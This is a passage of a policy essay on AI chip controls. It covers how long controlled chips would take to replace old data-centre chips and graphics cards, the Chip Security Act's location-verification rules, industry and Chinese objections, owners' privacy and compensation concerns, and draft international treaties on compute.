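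Huawei already makes enough chips to matter for inference. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 1.25 million Ascend chips. If each has 64 GB of memory, as Huawei's Ascend 910B does, it could run 24 agents using a 15 GB model. Together the chips could run about 30 million agents.

China might adopt similar controls under an international agreement, which is what flexHEGs were designed for. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that any country able to make chips could gradually leave such an agreement by producing chips without the controls. In their simple game-theory model, countries stay in the agreement if three conditions hold. Others must detect cheating quickly enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less. The countries must believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe. And they must not see winning the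 race as much better than keeping the existing balance of power.

Ansari points out that hardware controls depend on nearly all advanced chips being made by a few companies, mainly TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and that this concentration may not last. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs. Ansari also cites a model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own technology faster. Compulsory off-switches could have a similar effect, since foreign buyers who don't want Washington to be able to turn off their computers would have good reason to choose Huawei.

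## How long would it take for controlled chips to replace the old ones?

If governments began work on a rule in January 2027, controlled chips could supply 90% of the world's data-centre computing power by some time between 2031 and 2039. It would take until some time between 2038 and 2052 for 90% of the old graphics cards to go out of use. The estimates come from a simple sum and assume that every manufacturer complies, including Huawei:

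total delay = time to adopt a rule + time to design and produce the chips + time for the stock to turn over

### Before the first controlled chip

The time to adopt a rule is the hardest part to estimate. BIS took a year to tighten its October 2022 chip controls, so an agency with existing legal authority might need about that long. A new law or an international agreement would probably take longer. Three years is a reasonable guess for the slow case, though a rule might never pass.

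CNAS estimated that design and production would take 18 months to 4 years. If this work began only once the rule was in place, the first controlled chips would go on sale between mid-2029 and early 2034.

Manufacturers could save a year or more by starting work on the controls while governments are still debating them. CNAS recommends encouraging this and notes that governments wouldn't have to use the features immediately. A government could therefore require a dormant control first and decide later whether to switch it on. Controlled chips would already be replacing old ones by the time it decided.

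The replacement time also depends on which chips the rule covers. If it covered only new designs, Nvidia could go on selling uncontrolled chips for years. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in late 2022 and was still selling chips of that generation in late 2025, according to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's sales estimates. The calculations below assume a stricter rule, under which every chip sold after a certain date has the control.

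### Data centres

Old chips would quickly become a small part of data-centre capacity if the industry kept growing at its recent pace. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again in the first year of controlled chips, the old chips would make up a third of the new total. In general, if the stock grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips:

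old chips' share after t years = 1 ÷ g^t

| Growth in computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year, as in 2025 | 33% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Grows 2.6-fold each year, as in the latest estimate | 38% | 15% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% |
| Grows 1.5-fold each year | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% |
| Sales stop growing after a year of tripling | 60% | 43% | 33% | 23% |

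The rows with slower growth are probably more realistic, because controlled chips wouldn't go on sale before 2029 and growth has already slowed. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that manufacturers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

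A crash in AI investment would also slow the spread of controlled chips, because data centres would buy fewer new ones. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output, and warned that rapid growth might not continue after that.

Old chips would also still provide a lot of computing power after their share of the total fell, because they would keep working as before while the total grew. The stock is now about 50 million H100-equivalents. By mid-2029, about 280 million would lack the control if the stock doubled every year, or about 780 million if it tripled. One percent of the smaller figure is 2.8 million, about as much computing power as all capable home devices have today. With yearly doubling, each year of delay would double the uncontrolled stock.

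Old chips would also make up a larger share of the devices than of the computing power, because newer chips are faster. For example, Google's chip shipments rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the average controlled chip were twice as fast as the average old one, then after a year in which total computing power tripled, old chips would provide a third of it but make up half of all the chips.

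### How long data-centre chips last

Epoch AI estimates that a data-centre chip typically lasts three to six years. Retirement would remove few of the old chips at first, because most chips in a fast-growing stock are new. If the stock had been tripling every year, two-thirds of the old capacity would be less than a year old when controlled chips arrived. If chips lasted exactly six years, about two-thirds of the old capacity would still be running after five years and none after six. If they lasted exactly three years, 69% would still be running after two years and none after three.

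Lifespan matters more if sales stop growing. In the last row of the table, a six-year lifespan would cut the old chips' share after five years from 23% to 17%, and the share would fall to zero a year later.

Investors disagree about how long these chips last, mainly because the answer affects cloud companies' profits. AFP (2025) reports that before the AI boom, the largest cloud companies typically assumed their chips would last about six years, and that the investor Michael Burry called the situation "fraud". SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) argues that AI chips stay useful for much longer than such critics claim.

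Operators may replace a chip when it is no longer profitable to run, which can be long before it stops working. Experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that a chip is good for training large language models for 18 months to three years, and for less intensive tasks for several more years. Running a finished model is one of those tasks, so the longer lifespan applies here. Ordinary servers would also need replacing, because one with enough memory can run even a trillion-parameter model, though slowly. The same experts said that data centres usually replace ordinary processors every five to seven years.

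Data centres often have a reason to remove chips that still work. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), explains that when a data centre is short of electricity, a new chip can earn several times as much as an old one from the same power. A new generation also arrives every 12 to 18 months and lowers the price of older chips, so people who could not have afforded them new can then buy them.

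These buyers are much harder to regulate than a cloud company. Fortune (2025) describes strong demand for AI chips in China, partly met by the black market, and networks that link idle chips in homes, offices and former cryptocurrency mines. Some data-centre chips are awkward to use at home because they come as modules for special servers, but others are ordinary plug-in cards. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, so the oldest have already outlived the six-year estimate. An A100 that still works can run a model from August 2026 faster than most gaming cards.

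With a six-year lifespan, most old chips would leave the large data centres within about six years of the switch. Some would keep working elsewhere, where a government is less likely to find them.

### Graphics cards

The number of graphics cards isn't growing, so old ones disappear only as people stop using them. A common way to model this is to assume that the same fraction of the remaining cards goes out of use every year:

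share still in use after t years = e^(−t ÷ m)

Here m is the average life of a card in years, including time with second-hand owners. About 22% of the remaining cards go out of use each year if m is 4, and about 12% if m is 8. The table starts from 190 million cards, the lower estimate of the number in use today. Peddie forecasts 193 million for 2030, so the starting point should still be about right when controlled cards arrive.

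| Years after the switch | Average life of 4 years | Average life of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29%, or 54 million | 54%, or 102 million |
| 10 | 8%, or 16 million | 29%, or 54 million |
| 20 | 0.7%, or 1.3 million | 8%, or 16 million |

Dividing Peddie's number of cards in use by annual sales suggests that a card stays in use for four years on average. The true average could well be longer, because nobody counts the cards that people resell or keep in a second computer.

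At first, the real number would fall more slowly than the formula predicts, because few people throw away a card in its first year. But the formula correctly predicts that a few cards last a very long time. Some Steam users still had 2 GB cards in July 2026, and PCGamesN notes that popular cards of this size include the GTX 1050 and RX 550, which are nearly ten years old.

Most of the surviving cards would have too little memory for a 15 GB model. About 11 to 17% of today's cards have 16 GB or more. If the same share of surviving cards did, between 2 and 9 million cards that could run the model would be left after a decade. That estimate is probably too low, because the last uncontrolled cards on sale will tend to have more memory than today's average card.

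### The RTX 3060

The history of one popular card suggests the longer lifespan may be closer to the truth. Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 in February 2021, and it was the most used card in Steam's July 2026 survey, on 3.71% of machines. If cards last four years on average, only about a quarter of those sold at launch would still have been in use by then, compared with about half if they last eight. Nobody outside Nvidia knows exactly how many it sold, so we can't tell from the survey which lifespan is right. But the card's lead is easier to explain if more than a quarter of the early ones had survived.

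Nvidia had also started selling the RTX 3060 again. TechSpot (2026) reports that the company discontinued the card in 2024 and that the remaining stock had probably run out by December 2025. New ones appeared in American and European shops around the start of July 2026, at the 2021 price of about $330. tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) attributes the card's lead in July partly to this relaunch. The relaunch can't have contributed much by then, because the American shop Newegg published its listing only on 5 July and the first deliveries to China were a few dozen cards per region. Most of the RTX 3060s in the July survey must therefore have been several years old.

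The newer RTX 5070 caught up slowly. It was on 1.32% of Steam machines in July 2025 and 2.23% that November, according to HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 5070 Cracks Top 10 GPU List In Steam Survey* (2025). According to Schroth's *November Steam Survey* (2026), the two cards were level at 3.78% in October 2026. The RTX 5070 then took a narrow lead. A rule would cover every new card, not just one model, so controlled cards as a group would spread much faster than this.

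The survey is too noisy to measure turnover from month to month. *GeForce RTX 3060 Surges Past RTX 5070 In Wild Steam Survey Reversal* (Lilly, 2026) attributes the October result to a change in which regions took part. *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) reports that the share of machines with 16 GB of graphics memory fell from 25.9% in July to 17.07% in November. Gamers surely didn't throw away a third of their 16 GB cards in four months. The lower November figure makes it even more likely that July's was inflated.

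The relaunch also points to a possible loophole in any rule that exempts existing designs. Such a rule would let manufacturers bring back uncontrolled cards whenever newer models were scarce or expensive, and the number of old cards might not fall at all. Tom's Hardware's *Legacy Nvidia RTX 3060 12GB returns to retail* (2026) explains that the RTX 3060 uses older memory and an older Samsung manufacturing process with spare capacity. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in January that bringing back older cards was "a good idea". Closing the loophole would mean banning the sale of newly made cards with old designs, even during a shortage.

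### High prices and stockpiling

Expensive hardware gives people a reason to keep what they have. The average price of a PC rose by more than 18% in 2026 because of a memory shortage, according to *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch article for companies that manage other firms' computers. James (2026), in *Why is the NVIDIA RTX 3060 still the most popular GPU*, blames the price and poor availability of newer cards for the RTX 3060's long lead. A control would raise the cost of new chips and make them less attractive to anyone who wanted to run AI models freely. Both effects would lead people to keep old cards longer, on average.

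Buyers might also stock up before the rule took effect. They would have plenty of warning, since manufacturers need at least 18 months to design the new chips. Something similar may have happened on a small scale in the spring of 2026, when sales of high-end graphics cards jumped even though prices were rising. Peddie suspects people were rushing to buy before prices rose further.

If graphics card sales were 25% higher than usual for the two years before the rule, people would buy about 24 million extra uncontrolled cards. After ten years of normal use, 2 to 7 million of those would be left, though cards stored in their boxes would hardly have aged.

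Factories might not be able to make that many extra cards, though, because memory is already scarce. In data centres, Epoch AI found that demand had raised the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so buyers there already seem to be taking nearly everything manufacturers can produce. A rush would then mostly change who got the last uncontrolled chips. They would go to the highest bidders, including some of the buyers the government was worried about.

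A government could prevent a rush to buy uncontrolled chips by banning their sale without notice, but then nobody could sell AI chips or graphics cards until the controlled ones were ready. It could also limit how many each customer may buy. A limit would work better for companies ordering thousands of data-centre chips than for people buying one card in a shop.

### Windows 11 and its security chip

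Microsoft has already tried to move the world's PCs to Windows 11, which came out in October 2021 and officially requires a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip or an equivalent built into the processor. Windows 11 took five years to reach just over 70% of Windows PCs, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). Windows 10 still accounted for almost 28% of desktop web traffic worldwide a year after Microsoft ended regular support for it in October 2025, as *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reports.

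By coincidence, the formula gives almost the same figure, 29% after five years, for an average life of four years. But the security feature had a big head start, because Microsoft had required it in most new PC models since 2016. Many owners could therefore move to Windows 11 with just a free download. A control that existed only in new chips would spread more slowly.

The comparison favours chip controls in one respect. Many computers that still run Windows 10 have the security feature, but their owners haven't upgraded. A control that worked from the day of purchase wouldn't require owners to do anything.

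Microsoft also struggled to get the last users to move. It charges businesses €130 per computer for a second year of Windows 10 security updates, twice the price of the first year, and will double the price again for the third. Even so, *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported in July that about one in six Windows computers in business use still ran the old system and that upgrades were slowing. Microsoft had extended support into 2027 the month before. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft keeps Windows 10 alive longer, and it's a bigger issue*, asked readers of a Windows news site whether they would stay on the old system, and 68% said yes. Those readers chose to answer, so they don't represent all users, but they had little to gain from staying except familiarity. Someone who wants to run a forbidden model would have a much stronger reason to keep an old computer.

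### Fewer old devices, better models

The number of old devices would fall while the models that run on them kept improving, and so far the models have changed much faster. In June 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, answered 31% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In August 2025, a model from the Chinese company Tencent scored 61% with 4.2 billion parameters, less than 1/400 as many. It takes up about 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Even with the shorter average life, only about 40% of old graphics cards would have gone out of use in the little over two years between the two models.

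That test makes the small model look better than it is, perhaps because developers tuned it for questions of this kind. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, the Tencent model scored 52%, only slightly above the 49% that Anthropic's Claude 2 scored in July 2023. Still, a model that fits on a very cheap card had roughly matched one of the leading models of two years earlier.

Because of this, the number of old devices that can run a model with a given ability could rise for a while, even as people threw some away. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a 15 GB model, which 22 to 34 million of today's graphics cards can hold. If someone later fits the same ability into 7 GB, more than 100 million cards can run it. Retirements would then take about five years to bring the number back to where it started if cards last four years on average, or about ten years if they last eight.

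Models small enough to run on old chips can't keep improving forever, because a small file can hold only so much knowledge, but nobody knows where the limit is. Future models might also use number formats or designs that run badly on old chips, as the newest version of Nvidia's DLSS already does on the RTX 3060. Programmers have usually found a way to make new language models run on older hardware, but each generation takes more work.

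### When would old hardware stop mattering?

The three cases below combine the delays. They count from January 2027, and design starts only after the rule has passed.

| | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments adopt a rule | January 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| Controlled chips go on sale | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 | Early 2034 |
| Yearly growth in data-centre computing power | 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
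| Old chips fall below 10% of that computing power | 2031 | 2035 | 2039 |
| Average life of a graphics card | 4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| 90% of old graphics cards are out of use | 2038 | 2045 | 2052 |

The date that matters depends on what the government fears. If it fears falling behind a rival, the right measure is old chips' share of total computing power, and old chips could stop mattering in the early 2030s. For example, if a country refused licences to a foreign company in 2031, the company would still have its old chips, but its licensed competitors would have ten times as much computing power, and the company's share would shrink every year. This scenario assumes that the boom in data centres continues and that Huawei builds the same controls into its chips.

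Enough old chips would be gone by roughly the 2040s or 2050s to hinder an operation that needs thousands of devices, such as a criminal group running 10,000 agents. Twenty years after the switch to controlled chips, between 1.3 million and 16 million old graphics cards would still work, but only some would have enough memory. The group would have to find more than a thousand powerful old cards, keep them running without spare parts and perhaps write its own drivers. It could still succeed, but police might notice someone buying so many old cards.

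Old hardware could also stop mattering before the first controlled chip goes on sale. Suppose that in 2028 a model that runs at home can find security flaws as well as the best closed models of 2027. If software companies have already used those closed models to find and fix the same flaws, the home model will find few left to exploit. The lag of about a year between the best closed models and home models would then be enough protection, provided that people installed the fixes. The same lag might not protect against other dangers, such as a new biological weapon, because developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone could take more than a year.

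In the last scenario, someone publishes a 15 GB model that can guide a beginner through making such a weapon, and old hardware never stops mattering. Copies of the file don't wear out, and anyone who has one needs only a single working device to run it. Even with the shorter average life, more than a million old graphics cards would still be in use twenty years after the switch, along with old Macs and ordinary PCs.

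## What do governments, chip makers and owners accept?

The US Congress is close to requiring a way to check the location of exported data-centre AI chips. The measure wouldn't limit what those chips run, and it leaves out gaming cards, Macs and every chip inside the United States. Nvidia now offers its own location checks but has rejected any feature that could switch a chip off.

### The Chip Security Act

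Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect. A House committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives detailed wording, which may change before any law passes.

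The Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show whether the chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds.

Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. The amendment allows:

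- regular inspections or stocktakes at the place where the chip is supposed to be
- regular statements that all chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation the Secretary trusts
- signals that show roughly where the chip is
- any other method that the Secretary finds convincing

A large American cloud company could therefore comply without changing any chips. The Secretary could also set stricter requirements for some regions and companies than for others.

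CSIS described the original draft as excluding consumer hardware, and Huizenga's amendment does so in three separate places.

| Device | Would the amendment cover it? |
|---|---|
| New data-centre AI chip exported to Malaysia | Yes |
| Older data-centre AI chip in Malaysia, sold to another company there | Yes, at the time of the transfer |
| Data-centre AI chip in the United States | No |
| Gaming card | No |
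| Mac | No |
| Ordinary processor | No |

The act is unusual because, as the second row shows, it could apply to chips sold before it became law. But it would apply to them only when they changed hands abroad, and only to find out where they were. A second-hand A100 that stayed in Texas would be exempt.

The amendment also lets the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This would start the register that many hardware controls need, though it would cover only data-centre chips abroad.

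Under the amendment to the Chip Security Act, nothing in the act may be construed to direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or any other mechanism that may hinder what a chip can do. The act also does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to a chip for location checks. If another law gave the Secretary the power to require a kill switch, the Secretary might still be able to use it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's campaign page, *The Chip Security Act*, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

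The act's second stage requires the Secretary to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and allows the Secretary to then require them. According to CSIS, the original bill's list of features to study included slowing chips down.

Any stronger requirement would come late. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a campaigner with no legal training, compares the act's first version with the one the House committee passed in March 2026. The committee's version extends the deadline for basic checks from 180 days to a year, and the deadline for the study from one year to two. The Secretary would then have up to two more years to act on the study. If the president signed the act in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman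 also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so those being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive.

By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures that committee members want in the final version, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

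The AI Overwatch Act, the best known of three bills in the US Congress, would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. None of them had become law by 5 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

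### Checking a location by signal delay

Satellite positioning doesn't work well for this purpose, because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes an alternative based on the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a signal to the chip. The chip sends back a signed reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

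distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Each millisecond that a server waits for a chip's reply allows for at most 150 km between them. If a chip should be in Malaysia and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 900 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

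Critics quoted by CSIS say that a smuggler could fool the location check with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay would only make the chip look farther away, and the extra travel time would expose a proxy in Malaysia that forwarded the request to a chip in China.

The proxy could succeed by answering on its own if it had a copy of the chip's private key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests.

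Chips that don't reply are a bigger practical problem than chips that reply falsely. CSIS points out that AI chips have no internet connection of their own, that some data centres keep theirs offline for security, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't reply may therefore have been smuggled, or it may just be offline or not in use.

Location verification needs no new hardware. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, as saying the necessary update wouldn't be much work for Nvidia. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy.

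IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSIS gives a similar figure for the firmware alone and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the $500 million or more that CSIS says a leading AI chip costs to design.

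The most careful assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and concludes that signal checks backed by physical inspections would be the most robust approach. These checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But CSET also finds significant shortcomings that limit their net value, and thinks the debate has given these shortcomings too little attention.

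CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show which of two data centres in the same city has the chip. Light covers 20 miles and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a small unexplained network delay affects the estimate.

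CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on any of them. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent body to run the servers.

### A chip in the right place can run anything

A chip that passes every location check can still run any model for anyone with a login. CSIS cites critics' example of a chip in Singapore that might serve either an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same objection to the act. A single H200 can run about 62 agents using a 15 GB model, and its replies to a landmark server would not reveal who the agents were working for.

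Lawmakers know that chips can be used remotely from another country. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Location checks would not detect this use, because the chips are where they are supposed to be.

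Nvidia announced a partial answer three days before the hearing. It will require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the neoclouds must verify users' identity as well as their location. Verifying both would be more useful than verifying location alone, because a cloud company can cut off a customer it shouldn't be serving.

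The tool still wouldn't show which model the customer runs. According to Voltgrid News, it covers only 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the roughly 20 million data-centre AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start.

Home devices are even harder to restrict. A government already knows roughly where most gaming PCs are, since nearly all are in people's homes. Confirming that a particular PC is in Ohio wouldn't stop it from running the model on its disk.

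### Campaigners, industry and China

The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports the act because American chips have turned up in Chinese military systems. It stresses that the bill doesn't mandate a particular technology and that offline data centres could choose inspections. It also argues that the government wouldn't track chips itself, because companies would have to prove where theirs are. This is true of the basic requirement, but the amendment would also let the Secretary verify locations and keep the central record.

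The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, has called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's statements make that hard to accept for location checks. According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's backers, that the act's tracking requirements were technically doable. AI Frontiers notes that Nvidia has also said publicly that it could develop a system to transmit limited information about a chip's location.

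The industry's objection to the deadline is stronger. CSIS reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, while the original bill allowed six months. The revised bill largely answers this objection by setting a longer deadline and stating that it should not be read as requiring new location hardware.

Nvidia objects to kill switches on grounds of safety and trust as well as feasibility. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that building them into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. He rejected the comparison with features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use those. The distinction is fair, and it counts against any design that lets a regulator stop a chip without its owner's consent.

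By the end of 2026 Congress was investigating how Nvidia's chips had reached China, which left the company in a weaker position to resist controls. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the government sets policy and the company's responsibility is "to comply fully". He also defended open models, which he said help researchers examine AI and make it safer. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to defend them, since people who run open models at home often buy its cards.

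China objects to the controls and to chips that might contain them. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, could report its location and be shut down remotely. The regulator attributed the claims to American AI experts (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that the H20 had any back door. A year later, Beijing called the plan to add chip measures to the defence bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

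Friendlier countries might share some of China's suspicion. CSIS mentions that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. It also cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an encryption chip for consumer devices designed to give the American government access to the keys. Foreign companies responded by advertising products without it.

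The Clipper chip is a closer precedent for controls on gaming cards and Macs than for the Chip Security Act. It was meant for ordinary people's devices, and it gave the government a power over them that their owners didn't want. A location check on a data-centre chip is a much smaller imposition, but CSIS thinks even this could help foreign suppliers present themselves as more neutral.

### What owners could lose

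Consumer law penalises companies that make products worse after selling them, at least if they do so without telling buyers. Apple admitted in 2017 that updates were slowing older iPhones with worn batteries to prevent sudden shutdowns. France fined it €25 million in 2020 for not telling owners, and Apple agreed to pay up to $500 million to settle American lawsuits. A chip maker could avoid some of this legal risk by announcing that an update adds a licence check, but then the people the check was aimed at would know not to install the update.

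If a law ordered the check, owners might seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the US government to pay for private property it takes. They might not win. In 2018 the government reclassified bump stocks, attachments that make a rifle fire faster, as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in without payment. A federal appeals court refused compensation in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), partly because machine guns were already illegal when the owners bought the attachments. Someone who bought a graphics card for AI broke no existing ban, so that reasoning wouldn't easily apply.

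The Supreme Court threw out the bump stock rule in 2024 because the law didn't support the agency's reading of it. BIS would face the same kind of challenge if it relied on its power over exports to disable a card in an American home, so it would almost certainly need a new law. Compensating the owners of all 35 to 66 million capable devices at $330 each, the price of a new RTX 3060, would cost $12 billion to $22 billion.

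The effect on privacy depends on the design. A signal check reveals only a rough location and, according to Transformer, doesn't expose the data on the chip. A licence check could reveal much more about a home user. In Petrie's off-switch design, a chip needs a new licence every time it starts, so the licensing server could record when each person turned on their computer and from which internet address. A filter that read every prompt would be worse for privacy if it sent reports to anyone. Licences that people can download months in advance would reveal the least, but switching a chip off would then take months.

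Governments could also use an off-switch for purposes its designers never intended. For example, a regulator with the power to refuse licences to suspected criminals could also refuse one to a newspaper. Because a simple licence check stops everything the chip does, the newspaper might lose the use of its computers as well as its AI. A country in a trade dispute with Washington would fear the same kind of shutdown on a larger scale.

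A stolen firmware key could do more damage than a stolen licensing key. Someone with the regulator's licensing key could unlock chips and so defeat the control. Someone with the manufacturer's firmware key could write malicious firmware that every affected chip would accept as genuine, and use it to spy on owners or disable their computers. If that firmware also advanced the rollback counter, which blocks older firmware versions, the chip might then reject the manufacturer's repair.

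Hackers have already stolen security keys from hardware makers. In 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and demanded that the company remove its limit on cryptocurrency mining. The group leaked two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and other criminals used them to make malware look legitimate. A year later, an attack on the computer maker MSI exposed private keys used to protect the start-up of some of its PCs.

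Those keys existed for ordinary security reasons, so refusing to build a licence check wouldn't remove the risk of theft. But a compulsory check would make the keys more attractive to thieves and spies, and would give many people who have no grievance against Nvidia a reason to want them stolen.

Supporters of hardware controls have proposed sensible safeguards. Petrie's rule that several parties must sign each licence would stop one thief or one government from acting alone. CSET proposes that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the location servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Huizenga's amendment requires public consultation, and it requires the Secretary to prioritise reducing privacy and security risks when developing stronger mechanisms. These measures suit a system with a few thousand corporate owners, but they offer much less to home users. A home user whose licence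 failed would need a quick answer to an appeal, and there might be thousands of such appeals a day.

### What a treaty would leave alone

International proposals go much further than the Chip Security Act in controlling data centres but still exempt single devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race towards AI that surpasses humans. The treaty would require countries to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, whether its chips are existing or new, into declared, monitored facilities. Countries could begin without waiting for chips with built-in controls, because inspectors would monitor the facilities.

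A limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows a lot of inference. Sixteen H200s count as 16, because an H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. Together they have 2,256 GB of memory, enough to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,500 GB at 4 bits. They could instead run about 990 agents with a 15 GB model. About 75 RTX 5090 gaming cards would also be within the limit and could run 600 such agents.

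Someone who wanted 10,000 agents could divide the 161 H200s needed among 11 sites. This might well break the treaty, since the draft also counts chips that work together over a network. But 11 rooms with about 15 chips each would be far harder to find than a data centre.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University, also concentrates on large-scale AI and on AI controlled by states. It considers both security features inside chips and separate monitoring devices that inspectors could attach. Such devices suit chips made before an agreement, because nobody has to redesign the chip or trust its old firmware. Like the probes that measure a chip's electric current, they don't suit private homes.

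MIRI's draft would affect home users mainly by limiting which new models they could get. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. If it used as many for Qwen 3.8 27B, the total was:

6 × 27 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24

That is nearly six times the limit, so under such a treaty Alibaba couldn't have trained the model in the same way. The treaty could slow the improvement of home models without restricting gaming cards, although developers would probably find ways to get more out of a smaller training run. Both China and the United States would have to agree to it, and neither has accepted anything close.
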